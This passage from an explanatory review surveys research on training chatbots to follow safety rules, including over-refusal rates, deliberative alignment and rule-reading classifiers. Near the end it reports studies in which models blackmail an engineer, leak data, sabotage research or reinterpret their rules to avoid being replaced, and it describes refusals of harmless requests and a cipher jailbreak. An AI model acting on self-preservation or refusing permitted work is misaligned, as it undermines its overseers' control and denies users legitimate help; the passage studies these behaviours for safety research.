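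Mu and colleagues compared three chatbots about the size of GPT-4. People judged whether each reply was unsafe and whether it refused a harmless request, without knowing which chatbot had written it.

| Training | Replies without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness and human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
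| Helpfulness and Rule Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the first two columns, a kind of average that is high only if both are high. Rule Based Rewards scored 97.1, well above the 91.7 for human ratings. But the chatbot with no safety training scored 95.8, and chance could explain the difference between that and 97.1.

F1 also counts refusing a harmless request as equal to giving harmful help. Developers who worry more about harmful help might prefer the chatbot trained on human ratings. On 790 unsafe requests from real users' conversations, the project's own grader rated 4.0% of replies from the chatbot trained with Rule Based Rewards as unsafe, compared with 0.2% for the one trained on human ratings. Llama Guard 2, a separate classifier from Meta, put the figures at 4.8% and 1.2%.

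This experiment provides limited evidence about the effect of specific rules, because the people who provided the human ratings also worked from detailed rules, including how many points to deduct for an unwanted kind of refusal. Both chatbots therefore learned from a specific standard. The main difference was that one was trained with separate scores for each proposition, and the other with overall ratings from which a reward model had to infer the rules.

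That inference failed badly in the first chatbot trained on human ratings, which refused every harmless request in the test. The raters had used a model to generate the replies they rated, and their instructions didn't say how often to include a refusal of a harmless request. Only a third of the data on harmless requests contained such a refusal. The data therefore had about three times as many good refusals as bad ones, and the reward model learned that refusing was good, even though safety ratings made up only 1% of its data. The researchers added more bad refusals by hand and trained a second chatbot, the one in the table. With Rule Based Rewards, the grader checks each new reply during training, so it penalises unnecessary refusals as soon as they appear.

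The researchers ran several ablations with a smaller chatbot, for which the full method had an F1 of 94.1:

- **Less human data.** The method used 518 replies labelled by people, mostly to improve the grader's instructions. When a chatbot trained on human ratings had only 518 rated replies to learn from, its F1 was 81.5. Different people had done the labelling, so this is a rough comparison.
- **Weights set by hand.** Two sets of hand-chosen weights gave F1 scores of 93.1 and 92.9. They made the chatbot safer but caused more over-refusal. With the larger weights, 98.6% of replies were safe, but the chatbot refused about 12% of harmless requests, compared with about 6% for fitted weights. (The table of raw results seems to have the two column headings swapped, so these figures follow the paper's charts and text.)
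- **Smaller graders.** The largest grader judged 93.6% of propositions correctly and the smallest only 43.8%. Safety stayed about the same with weaker graders, but over-refusal increased.
- **A cautious starting point.** Adding the rules to a reward model that had learned from human safety ratings cut over-refusal by 16 percentage points.

The small gap between fitted and hand-set weights suggests that the separate propositions contributed more to performance than the fitting did. The result for smaller graders suggests that checking such a system only for unsafe replies is not enough, because a poor grader might pass that check while making the chatbot much less useful.

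The tests covered erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. The method requires a policy worked out in advance, and Mu and colleagues expect it to be harder to use where quality is a matter of taste, as with essays. They used many of the same propositions for training and for their automated tests, so a mistake by the grader could have affected both. The human evaluation is a partial check on this, though the evaluators were researchers on the team.

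### Choosing rules from a long list

Detailed standards tend to grow, so developers have to decide how many rules to apply at once. Li and colleagues built a system that picks five rules out of 100 for each pair of replies, and compared it with simpler methods. They used each method to label 1,000 pairs, trained a reward model on each set of labels and tested it on 740 prompts.

| How the labels were made | Overall safety score | Score on harmless prompts |
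|---|---|---|
| Five rules chosen for each pair | 95.1 | 93.2 |
| All 100 rules | 93.9 | 95.6 |
| GPT-4's own judgement, no rules | 93.4 | 96.0 |
| Five random rules for each pair | 93.3 | 95.4 |
| The same five random rules throughout | 92.9 | 96.0 |

Choosing the rules for each pair gave the best overall score. It beat using all 100 rules by 1.2 points, or about nine prompts, and most of that difference comes from a set of 136 questions that a chatbot shouldn't answer. On 250 harmless prompts that only sound dangerous, the reward model scored the worst of those in the table, so a chatbot trained with it might refuse more of them.

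Five rules picked at random did no better than GPT-4's judgement without any rules, while all 100 rules, which include any relevant ones, did slightly better. A different model applied the rules, so this isn't a clean comparison. But it suggests that a specific rule helps only when it is relevant to the case. For example, a rule on mental health doesn't help judge two replies about data privacy.

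*Chain of Risk* (2026) reports a similar effect without any training. The researchers *steered* models that reason in writing, adjusting their internal activity as they wrote in directions associated with various safety principles. When the system selected the relevant principles for each request, the share of unsafe output from a 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 60% to 15%. With all the principles active at once, it fell by only 5 percentage points. A 7-billion-parameter model improved by 40 points with selection and 25 without. Irrelevant principles caused problems in both studies, but the numbers don't transfer to systems like Sparrow because steering is very different from training on labels.

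A long list may also contain many near-duplicates. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) cut a list of 58 principles to 15, using a statistical method for finding principles that lead to similar choices. A model trained on the 15 kept its strong results on safety tests and its ability in mathematics and reasoning. This fits the finding in *Constitutional AI* that adding principles didn't make replies less harmful.

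### Bans, positive wording and examples

Kyrychenko and colleagues also studied wording. They had a language model choose between replies using each of 185 principles and compared its choices with people's. The model's choices matched people's more closely when the principle was positive, such as choosing the most reliable reply, than when it was negative, such as choosing the least unreliable. They also matched more closely when the principle was about behaviour than when it was about character traits.

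After training, though, the models followed negative principles better than positive ones. The wording that best describes what people want may therefore not be the easiest for a model to learn. These results give some support to the decision to write most of Sparrow's rules as bans, but they come from training on comparisons between replies, whereas Sparrow's raters judged violations one rule at a time.

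*Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a model's instructions. One was a detailed safety code covering twelve kinds of hazard. The other was a short, general rule about respecting social norms and the law, with example cases showing how to apply it. The models had to reason about the instructions before they replied.

When the researchers put the instructions in the prompt, the short rule with examples led to fewer harmful replies than the long code in all three models they tested. With the long code, the smallest Llama model complied with 2.6% of plainly harmful requests, compared with 0.6% with no instructions and 0.3% with the short rule with examples. These percentages probably represent only a few requests, but the short rule with examples also usually did better than the long code when the researchers used known techniques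 for getting around a model's safety training. Against those techniques, however, both versions made the Llama models more vulnerable than no instructions did in nearly every test.

The long code also made all three models refuse more harmless requests. Jin and colleagues suggest that the code made the models pay too much attention to alarming words, such as "eliminate" in a question about eliminating jobs. They also think the models concentrated on the listed hazards and neglected unlisted ones. If so, a list can make a model worse at recognising harms that aren't on it, much as specific principles made Anthropic's reward models worse at recognising ordinary harm.

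The researchers then fine-tuned two of the models on reasoning about 500 harmful requests. Models trained on reasoning from the short rule and examples were again safer and more helpful than those trained on reasoning from the long code. Over-refusal increased much less than it had when the instructions were in the prompt.

These experiments changed the length of the rules and the presence of examples at the same time, so a long code with examples might have done just as well. Sparrow's rules combine elements of both approaches, since each rule is short and specific, and the labelled conversations serve as examples of how to apply it.

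### When a specific rule is worth writing

A specific rule is most useful when a model couldn't work out the requirement from a broad principle, as with the rule against financial advice. A chatbot told to do what is best for humanity might well decide that people benefit from free investing tips. A company may still want to forbid them because of the law or the risk of being sued, so it has to give the chatbot an explicit rule.

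*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) tested this with an AI tool that looks for hazards in engineered systems. A generic list of principles did no better than no principles, with average safety scores of 1.05 and 1.03. When the researchers used 21 principles written for the task, the score rose to 1.85, and the share of fully safe responses rose from 10% to 80%. Adding the generic list to the 21 principles made no measurable difference. General principles may be more useful in everyday conversation, because a model probably knows more about ordinary politeness than about the requirements of hazard analysis.

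General rules seem to help most with borderline cases under specific rules. *STAR-S* (2026) trains models to reason about written safety rules of both kinds. Removing the general rules made the models refuse more harmless requests but hardly changed their safety. This is a little surprising, since general rules would seem to matter mainly for harms that the specific rules don't list. Perhaps they help a model recognise that a request resembling a forbidden one is harmless.

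Developers can combine specific rules with a general standard. Anthropic now gives its Claude models a constitution of mostly general guidance, and may add guidelines on specific issues such as medical advice and cybersecurity. The company says these guidelines often contain knowledge or context that the model lacks by default. Sparrow's general harm rule supplemented its specific rules by revealing other harms, for which the developers could then write specific rules.

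None of these studies trained two chatbots on the same conversations, one with separate rules and one with a general standard, and then had people probe both for listed and unlisted harms. Anthropic's matched reward models come closest, but a reward model only scores replies. A chatbot trained on those scores may learn to produce replies that neither the rules nor the feedback model was designed to handle.

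## Tests with new prompts and with rules left out of training

Some researchers test how far safety training carries over by keeping the rules the same and changing the prompts, for example by translating them or disguising the request. Others withhold a rule during training, then give the model its text and see whether the model can apply it. Training in English alone isn't enough to make a model safe in other languages, even when the rules are the same. Giving a classifier the text of a new rule helps it considerably, but training it on examples of that rule helps more.

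### How new the prompts are

LaMDA's safety test and its training data came from the same collection of adversarial conversations, written by the same pool of people under the same instructions. If one of them liked to bring up religion and then pretend to take offence, that tactic probably appeared in both. The fall in unsafe replies is therefore good evidence about new conversations with those people, but weak evidence about conversations with other people who use different methods.

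A change of method can matter a great deal even when the definition of an offensive message stays the same. In the Facebook project, a classifier trained on ordinary offensive messages did far worse on messages designed to fool a classifier than a classifier trained on messages of that kind.

A stricter test than LaMDA's leaves a whole style of attack or a whole language out of the training data, so that the model can't rely on having seen it before.

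### Deliberative alignment: teaching a model the policy

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a training method of the same name for *reasoning models*, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. The paper attributes many safety failures to earlier methods that required models to answer instantly and to infer the developer's standard from labelled examples instead of being shown it. Both points apply to LaMDA and Sparrow. Sparrow's rule reward model reads the text of each rule, but the chatbot learns only from the resulting scores and from sample conversations.

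OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, without any safety data, and proceeds as follows:

1. The developers collect prompts and label each with a safety category, such as illicit behaviour.
2. They put the policy for that category in the model's *system prompt*, the instructions that come before a conversation. The model then writes a chain of thought that refers to the policy, followed by an answer.
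3. A second model, which also has the policy, scores the results, and the developers discard the poor ones.
4. They remove the policy from the system prompts and fine-tune the model on the remaining prompts, chains of thought and answers.
5. In reinforcement learning, the second model uses the policy to reward good answers.

Removing the policy in step 4 is essential. The chains of thought still refer to the policy, but it is no longer in the model's context, so the model can predict them well only by learning what the policy requires.

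A chain of thought gives the model more information than a violation label does. Suppose the policy forbids financial advice, and a user asks for a scene in which a broker recommends three real companies. If the model writes the scene, a rater's label would show only that the reply broke the rule. A chain of thought might explain that the recommendation is still financial advice when a character gives it, but that the scene would be fine with invented companies. The model could use the same reasoning for a song or a script.

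Nobody has to write the chains of thought or the answers by hand. In the full paper, Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024) argue that this will matter more as models improve, because fewer people will be qualified to label the models' answers. They want to reserve human expertise for evaluation.

### What OpenAI tested

OpenAI compared o1, a model trained with this method, with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. It used two public tests: StrongREJECT, which contains known attacks, and XSTest, which contains harmless requests that sound dangerous. The o1 models struck a better balance than the others between resisting the attacks and answering the harmless requests.

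But o1 differed from the other models in many ways, including how much it reasoned in general, so the comparison can't show how much of the benefit came from learning the policy. Guan and colleagues also ran ablations, which provide better evidence about the parts of the method. They found that fine-tuning on the chains of thought gave the model a strong starting point, and that reinforcement learning then refined its reasoning about safety.

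In its announcement, OpenAI also reports "strong generalization to out-of-distribution safety scenarios", meaning situations unlike those in training, but gives no figures. Its main example is a request in a simple cipher that replaces each letter with another. The user wants a payment method that the police can't trace, and tells o1 not to print the decoded message. In its chain of thought, o1 decodes the request, notes that the user is trying to trick it, considers the policy on illicit behaviour and decides to refuse.

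The example suggests why reasoning might help with unfamiliar attacks. A cipher changes the form of a request but not its content. Once the model has decoded the request into plain English, it can apply a rule it knows, as it would with an ordinary prompt. This can work only for disguises the model can undo, and one chosen example doesn't show how often it succeeds.

Deliberative alignment also teaches the model a particular policy. If OpenAI changed its rule on financial advice, the model would probably keep recalling the old version until someone retrained it or put the new one in its prompt. Guan and colleagues expect OpenAI's policies to keep changing. Their results are evidence of how the model handles new prompts under a policy it was trained on, and testing it on new rules would need a different experiment.

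### The same rules in other languages

Translation is a particularly clean test because the rule and the content of the request can both stay the same. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani built RefusEU, a dataset of refusals in 12 European languages. They trained models with *direct preference optimisation*, which adjusts a model using pairs of better and worse replies, without a separate reward model. Training in English alone wasn't enough to make the models safe in other languages, even for kinds of harm that the English data covered. Training in several languages could improve safety. This is fairly strong evidence because the researchers controlled which languages each model trained on.

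The language of the reasoning may matter as well as the language of the prompt. BlueDot's *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”* describes a small experiment from an AI safety course project. The experiment extended to several languages a method called STAR-1, which trains a reasoning model on about 1,000 examples to refuse for reasons based on a policy. The author found that translating the chains of thought could be the difference between a model that was "safe in English" and one that was "safe across languages". The model had only 1.5 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for larger ones.

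Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, trained other models on refusals from an OpenAI o1 model to help them resist attacks in many languages. As the title indicates, the training made the models less safe. One possible reason is that a refusal such as "I can't help with that" doesn't include the rule that applies or the reason it applies. A model trained on such replies has to infer the policy from examples, which is the problem that deliberative alignment was meant to solve.

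### When more reasoning makes a model less safe

*Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026) reports that as models reasoned more deeply, their accuracy on ordinary inputs improved but their alignment steadily worsened. The researchers found this in the Qwen3 family of open models, and then in Claude Haiku 4.5 and GLM-4.6. They got similar results when they prompted standard models to reason at greater length. They call the problem "Alignment Collapse" and consider it an inherent weakness of reasoning models.

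A longer chain of thought could cause this by giving the model more chances to find an excuse. If a user asks how to steal customers' card details from a shop, the model might decide that the user must be a security tester, although the user never said so. It could then answer in full while its reasoning appears to follow the policy.

These results mean that a developer can't assume a model will apply the rules more carefully just because it has more time to think. They don't directly contradict OpenAI's results, because deliberative alignment rewards a model for reasoning well about a policy, which is different from making it reason for longer.

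Some earlier behaviour may survive deliberative alignment. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behaviour to the base model, the model as it was before this training, and uses that finding to improve safety while the model is running. If the training adds new behaviour without fully removing the old, an unfamiliar prompt could bring the old behaviour back.

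### From new prompts to new rules

A model can't apply a held-out rule without receiving its text. LaMDA's safety discriminator doesn't take rules as input, so adding a 23rd rule would require new labels and more training. Sparrow's rule reward model takes the rule's text as input, so in principle its developers could give it a new rule without retraining. But the 8% violation rate and the comparison between Sparrow's classifiers were both measured on rules from the training data, so neither shows how well the reward model would apply a rule left out of training.

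Gupta, Liu and colleagues (2022), at Carnegie Mellon University and Amazon, worked on a similar idea in *Dialguide*. They paid crowdworkers to write guidelines of the form "if x, then y", where x describes a situation in a conversation and y describes what the reply should contain. They encouraged the workers to be general, for example by writing about learning a musical instrument instead of the piano. A model picks the guidelines that suit a conversation, then either writes a reply that follows one of them or checks whether an existing reply does. Developers can add or change guidelines without retraining the model.

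At the time, models needed special training to check whether a reply followed a guideline. A model with 3 billion parameters, already trained on many dialogue tasks, was right in only 49% of cases, while always answering "no" would have been right in 62%. After training on the new dataset, the model was right in 90.8%.

Gupta and colleagues also made the test harder by asking people to edit replies that followed a guideline, changing as little as possible, so that they no longer did. With these edited replies included, accuracy was 89.2% for a model that had trained on similar edits and 86.2% for one that hadn't. It is harder to succeed on the edited replies by matching words, because they share most of their wording with the originals.

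The workers wrote each guideline for a particular conversation, so most guidelines in the test were probably new to the model. But the 90.8% figure comes from everyday small talk. The researchers also collected guidelines for conversations about unsafe topics, but didn't label whether replies in those conversations followed them. *Dialguide* is therefore early evidence that models can check replies against written instructions, but it isn't evidence about safety rules.

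### Classifiers that read a policy when they run

By 2025, general language models could do much of this checking without special training. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released that year, is an open classifier that takes a policy and a text as input and reasons about whether the text violates the policy. A developer can change the policy without retraining the classifier.

In *GSPR*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained smaller models to do the same job. Their classifier receives a list of policies and a text, decides whether the text is safe, and names the category it violates if it isn't. The training data includes 167 policies from 19 lists. Each example shows a sample of the policies from one list, always including the correct policy, so the classifier can't succeed by memorising a single list.

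The researchers first fine-tuned the classifier on 1,383 examples of reasoning from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They then used reinforcement learning with the reward

R = R_format × (a × R_safety + b × R_category), where a + b = 1

R_safety is 1 if the safe/unsafe verdict is right, and R_category is 1 if the category is right; each is otherwise 0. R_format is 1 for a correctly formatted answer, 0.5 if the answer runs on too long after the reasoning, and 0 if the format is wrong. If a and b were both 0.5, a correct verdict with the wrong category would earn only half the reward. The reward therefore favors answers based on the list over answers based on what generally sounds dangerous.

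The researchers tested the classifiers on four datasets whose policies weren't in the training data. The table shows average accuracy and includes RSafe, an earlier method that trains with a fixed list of policies.

| Classifier | Safe or unsafe | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, without this training | 86.9% | 54.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with GSPR | 92.8% | 79.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, without this training | 92.7% | 76.5% |
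| Qwen3-8B with GSPR | 93.1% | 79.9% |
| Qwen3-8B with RSafe | 91.8% | 18.5% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 89.0% | 71.2% |

GSPR greatly improved the older Qwen2.5 model but made little difference to Qwen3. Without GSPR training, Qwen3 had a slightly higher F1 score for safe/unsafe verdicts than the GSPR-trained version on two of the four datasets and matched it on a third. Most of Qwen3's ability to apply a new policy therefore came from its general training.

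The RSafe result suggests that safety training can also damage this ability. The researchers trained RSafe on the same data as GSPR, and category accuracy fell from 76.5% to 18.5%. When they kept RSafe's reward but varied the policies in the prompt, accuracy was 72.2%. Varying the policies therefore seems to preserve a classifier's ability to use new ones. Another possible explanation is that the RSafe model still had its old list in the prompt during the test, so it was never given the names of the new categories.

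It is also unclear how new these policies were. They came from other datasets, but a new definition of hate speech or violence overlaps heavily with an old one. One of the datasets, HEx-PHI, appears to contain only unsafe items, judging by how its accuracy and F1 scores relate. If so, a classifier that labeled everything unsafe would get a perfect safe/unsafe score on it. Naming the correct category was much harder on this dataset, and the best classifier did so in only 58% of cases.

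### BabelSafe: leaving out one rule in ten

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BABELSAFE*, tested held-out rules more directly. They collected 17 laws, draft laws and official guidelines on AI from 13 jurisdictions, and used GPT-5 to extract rules from each in its original language. This produced 157 rules in Chinese but only 10 in Turkish. Some rules restrict content, while others cover AI developers' duties, such as disclosing that content is AI-generated or providing human oversight.

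The researchers generated four kinds of test item for the rules:

- **Seed queries** are requests that violate a rule. Each has a harmless twin that differs as little as possible.
- **Refined queries** hide the violation in professional or bureaucratic language. Their harmless twins mention the same alarming subjects but ask for something allowed.
- **Attack-enhanced queries** are refined queries with extra text intended to fool a classifier.
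- **Responses** are replies to refined queries, written to fall close to the boundary of the rule.

Five language models judged each item against its rule, and the researchers kept only items on which at least four agreed. In samples shown to people, individual annotators agreed with the models' labels 88.1% of the time for seed queries but only 72.6% of the time for responses. Some of a classifier's apparent mistakes on responses may therefore be cases on which people would disagree.

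Zhao and colleagues then trained BabelGuard, a classifier with 7 billion parameters that can take rules as part of its input. In the first stage of training, they left out a random 10% of the rules and every BabelSafe example based on them. They tested the classifier on items for the missing rules, with and without the relevant rule in its input. They then trained it on the missing rules and tested it again. The table shows F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1.

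| Test items | Held-out rule, text not given | Held-out rule, text given | After training on the rule, text given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed queries | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Refined queries | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Responses | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Average | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

Providing the text of the rule raised the average from 0.61 to 0.75, and training on examples of the rule raised it further to 0.85. The text alone therefore produced a little more than half of the total improvement, without any labelled examples of the rule from BabelSafe. This is a substantial benefit for a developer who wants to add a rule quickly.

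On seed queries, giving the classifier the rule's text raised the share of violations it caught from 65% to 77% and lowered false alarms from 16% to 9%, so the improvement wasn't due to simply calling more items unsafe. The text also helped against attacks, raising the share of attack-enhanced queries flagged from 48% to 70%.

On refined queries, training on examples raised the share of violations caught from 72% to 96%, but it also raised false alarms from 4% to 18%, an increase that the F1 scores do not show. The harmless refined queries deliberately mention forbidden subjects, so a chatbot would be likely to over-refuse them. A developer who mainly wants to avoid false alarms on such requests might do better to give the classifier only the text.

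The results for responses are the most relevant to systems like LaMDA and Sparrow, whose classifiers judge a chatbot's replies. When given the text of a rule left out of its training, BabelGuard caught only 42% of the replies that violated it. Training on the rule raised this only to 50%, so the unfamiliar rule was not the main difficulty. BabelSafe's training data contains no replies, so the classifier had less training on this kind of text, and the test replies were borderline by design.

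### How new a held-out rule can be

Leaving a rule out of training doesn't necessarily remove everything similar to it. BabelSafe's Dutch, French, German, Italian and Spanish rules all draw on the EU AI Act. If the random selection removed the German version of a rule, the Dutch and Italian versions probably remained in the training data. BabelGuard also trained on 50,000 examples from two general safety datasets, which may have covered some of the same harms. The average of 0.75 may therefore overstate how well the classifier would do with a rule unlike any in its training data.

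Zhao and colleagues distinguish adding a rule to a familiar set of regulations from applying an entirely unseen set, which they call "a separate challenge" that their experiment doesn't address. A classifier applying a new country's law would have to interpret its terms without having trained on any of its rules.

The results for gpt-oss-safeguard give a rough idea of how a classifier might do without BabelSafe's training data. With the relevant rule in its input, the 20-billion-parameter version scored 0.85 on seed queries, 0.84 on refined queries and 0.61 on responses. Its average of 0.77 is close to BabelGuard's 0.75 on held-out rules. The comparison is approximate because gpt-oss-safeguard's scores cover all the rules and OpenAI may have trained it on similar ones.

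gpt-oss-safeguard flagged only 43% of attack-enhanced queries and wrongly flagged 27% of harmless seed queries. BabelGuard had trained on attack-enhanced queries for other rules, so its training covered the style of attack even when the rule was new. It was also about nine times faster.

Classifiers with fixed categories did much worse. Qwen3Guard-8B scored 0.61 on seed queries and only 0.08 on refined ones. These results show that general categories of unsafe content are a poor substitute for the text of a specific regulation. The classifiers may still be good at the job they were built for, because they didn't receive the rules, and many of BabelSafe's rules have nothing to do with ordinary harmful content.

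In the held-out test, BabelGuard received only the relevant rule. A real system would often have to find that rule in a longer list. When Zhao and colleagues gave the classifier three to six rules at once, its scores were almost the same, but they had trained it on those rules. It is still unknown whether the classifier could pick out an unfamiliar rule from a list of a hundred.

### Recognising a violation and avoiding one

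GSPR and BabelGuard judge text that someone else wrote. A chatbot that has to follow a new rule has a harder task, because it must detect that the rule applies before breaking it, find a different reply that is still useful, and keep to the rule if the user objects.

Suppose a bank adds the rule "Do not predict interest rates". A classifier can easily recognise that "rates will fall by spring" breaks it. But if a user asks the bank's chatbot whether to fix their mortgage rate now, the most natural answer contains a prediction, even though the user didn't ask for one. To obey the rule, the chatbot has to anticipate this and explain the choice another way, perhaps by comparing what the user would pay if rates rose or fell.

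A chatbot can also avoid violations without recognising them, for example by refusing to discuss mortgages at all, so a test of avoidance has to check for over-refusal too.

Reasoning models provide some evidence that recognising harm isn't enough to make a model refuse. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) describes a 2025 study that examined the internal activity of such models. The study found that many poorly aligned models correctly identified harmful prompts. Signs of an intention to refuse remained strong through most of their reasoning, but dropped sharply just before the models began to answer.

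A chain of thought can apply the policy correctly and still have too little influence on the answer, which also complicates Guan and colleagues' hope that reasoning about policies will make models "right for the right reasons". OpenAI's attack tests do measure o1's final answers, and tests in other languages measure whether models refuse harmful requests, but these tests vary only the prompts and keep the rules the same. GSPR and BabelSafe test new rules, but only whether models can recognise whether text follows them. *Dialguide* tests both recognising and writing replies that follow a guideline, though its guidelines mostly describe what a reply should include rather than what it must leave out.

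A developer can use a classifier to reject a chatbot's drafts that break the new rule. BabelGuard's results allow a rough estimate of the benefit. Suppose 20% of a chatbot's drafts break the rule, and the system keeps writing new drafts until the classifier accepts one. If the classifier catches 42% of violations and raises no false alarms, about 12.7% of the replies that users see will still break the rule. If it catches 50%, as it did after training on the held-out rules, about 11.1% will. Ordinary violations are probably easier to catch than BabelSafe's borderline replies, so a real filter might do better.

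Using the same classifier as a reward in reinforcement learning would be riskier, because training changes what the chatbot writes. If users like replies that break the rule, training would favour the violations that the classifier misses. BabelGuard missed more than half of the borderline replies that broke a held-out rule.

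## Tests in situations that no rule describes

When no rule covers a harm, there is no rule text to give a classifier or a chatbot, so the chatbot has to rely on whatever else it has learned. In 2026, several teams tried to teach models more than rules by training them on documents about how they should behave and why, before fine-tuning them on examples of good behaviour. Some teams found large improvements in unfamiliar situations, while others found that later training or a few contrary examples removed most of the benefit.

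Researchers call this extra stage *alignment midtraining* because it usually comes between pre-training and fine-tuning. A language model writes the documents in the style of ordinary web text, such as blog posts, news articles and reports. The model being trained learns from them as it does from any pre-training text.

### The same examples, different values

Examples of good behaviour often fit more than one motive. A chatbot trained on conversations in which it declines to give stock tips could learn to protect users from losses or to protect its developer from lawsuits, and either motive would produce the same refusals. But if a trader wanted to win back lost savings tonight, a chatbot that had learned to protect users would urge the trader to stop, while one that had learned to avoid lawsuits might offer encouragement.

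*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) studies this ambiguity with a toy example about cheese. The researchers wrote two specifications with the same preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, but different reasons for them. One attributed the preferences to valuing affordable, accessible things, and the other to a liking for American culture. The researchers trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1-8B, a small pre-trained Meta model, on documents about each specification, then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations about cheese.

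The two models expressed different values on subjects that the conversations did not cover. The first preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but not on the cheese conversations showed the values less strongly. The documents therefore seem to have affected what the models learned from the conversations.

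Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six models and got mixed results. They wanted to separate two effects. Documents praising America might make a model more pro-American directly, whatever it later learned about cheese, or they might change how it generalises from the cheese conversations. If T is how strongly a model expresses the value, the second effect is

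[T(documents, cheese) − T(no documents, cheese)] − [T(documents, no cheese) − T(no documents, no cheese)]

If the documents raise T by 20 points with or without the cheese conversations, the result is zero, which means the documents simply changed the model's opinions. Across six models and two values, the result was clearly positive in six of the twelve cases, marginally positive in one, and indistinguishable from zero in five. The Llama model showed the effect for America but not for affordability. Baines and colleagues used one training run per condition and had to reconstruct some of the data, so these results don't refute the original experiment, but they suggest that the effect is unreliable in small models.

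### An agent that learns of its replacement

Li and colleagues also tested a more serious behaviour, *agentic misalignment*, in which an AI agent does something unethical to protect itself or its goals. In the test, the model handles a company's email and finds messages showing that the company may replace it. It can prevent this, for example by leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger.

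The specification for this experiment discusses self-preservation directly. It explains how fear of termination can distort judgement and draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage calm about being replaced. The fine-tuning data consisted of single questions and answers, with no tools or emails. The table shows how often two Qwen models took a harmful action.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
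|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 68% | 54% |
| Example conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then example conversations | 5% | 7% |

The middle row imitates the supervised stage of deliberative alignment but leaves out its reinforcement learning, so the table doesn't compare midtraining with OpenAI's full method. The benefit of midtraining also depends on the amount of fine-tuning data. With 80,000 example conversations, Qwen3 reached almost zero without the documents. Li and colleagues note that midtraining might therefore add little to very extensive training on reasoning.

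Baines and colleagues retested the released models and found rates of 3% for Qwen2.5 and 11% for Qwen3, close to the original figures. However, the improvement was fragile. When they replaced 2% of Qwen2.5's example conversations with ones that went against the specification, its rate of harmful actions rose from 6% to 31%. With 20% contrary examples, the rate was 67%, about the same as without any extra training. The documents still helped, since a model trained without them reached 65% with only 2% contrary examples.

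The specification had covered self-preservation at length, so this experiment tested a familiar topic in a new situation. The results show that a model can carry a principle over from conversations to work as an agent, but they leave open whether it would avoid a harm its developers had never thought of.

### Rules alone or rules with reasons

Li and colleagues then used midtraining to compare three ways of writing a specification with the same five rules. The first version stated only the rules, the second added the reasons behind each rule, and the third divided each rule into many more specific ones. The second and third versions were equally long, and the models for all three versions trained on the same amount of text.

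Both additions reduced agentic misalignment compared with the bare rules. The reasons had a clearer advantage on *policy misuse*, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful act. For example, an agent with a rule about protecting the company might argue that the rule requires it to stop its own replacement.

| Specification | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5 | Policy misuse, Qwen3 |
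|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with more specific rules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

This is useful evidence because the length of the text can't explain the difference between the last two rows. Explaining what a rule is for probably leaves a model less room to twist it. But more detailed rules helped too, so the experiment doesn't support the view that models learn nothing general from rules. It also tested only one set of five rules and one kind of misconduct.

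### What worked on Claude

Anthropic studied the same problem because its Claude Opus 4 model had blackmailed an engineer in up to 96% of runs of one test. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trace this mainly to a gap in safety training, which at the time consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. They think a model working as an agent fell back on what it had learned in pre-training about how AIs behave in stories. As evidence, they report that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

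The researchers first tried training the model on situations much like those in the test. They generated thousands of *honeypots*, scenarios in which an AI could reach its goal by doing something unethical, and kept only the responses in which the model didn't do so. This helped surprisingly little. They then generated new responses with a system prompt that also told the model, for example, to be open about uncertainty and leave final decisions to people, and they removed these extra instructions before training. The new responses showed the same good behaviour but discussed the ethics of the situation more.

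In the third dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks Claude for advice. In one example, an engineer at a power grid wants automated defences to act against hackers more often without human approval. Claude declines to pick a threshold by itself, discusses ways to speed up approvals, and suggests involving the people responsible for operations and risk. The table gives Sonnet 4's average rate of misconduct across three tests, which cover blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

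| Training data | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None of these | | 22% |
| Honeypots, good behaviour only | about 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More honeypots with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The second and third rows are good evidence that reasons matter, because the examples in both show the same behaviour. The researchers repeated some of these comparisons with 8,000 conversations in each dataset and got similar results. The wording of the answers in the advice data also mattered a lot. Claude had rewritten each answer with the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution in its prompt, and without that step the rate was 19%.

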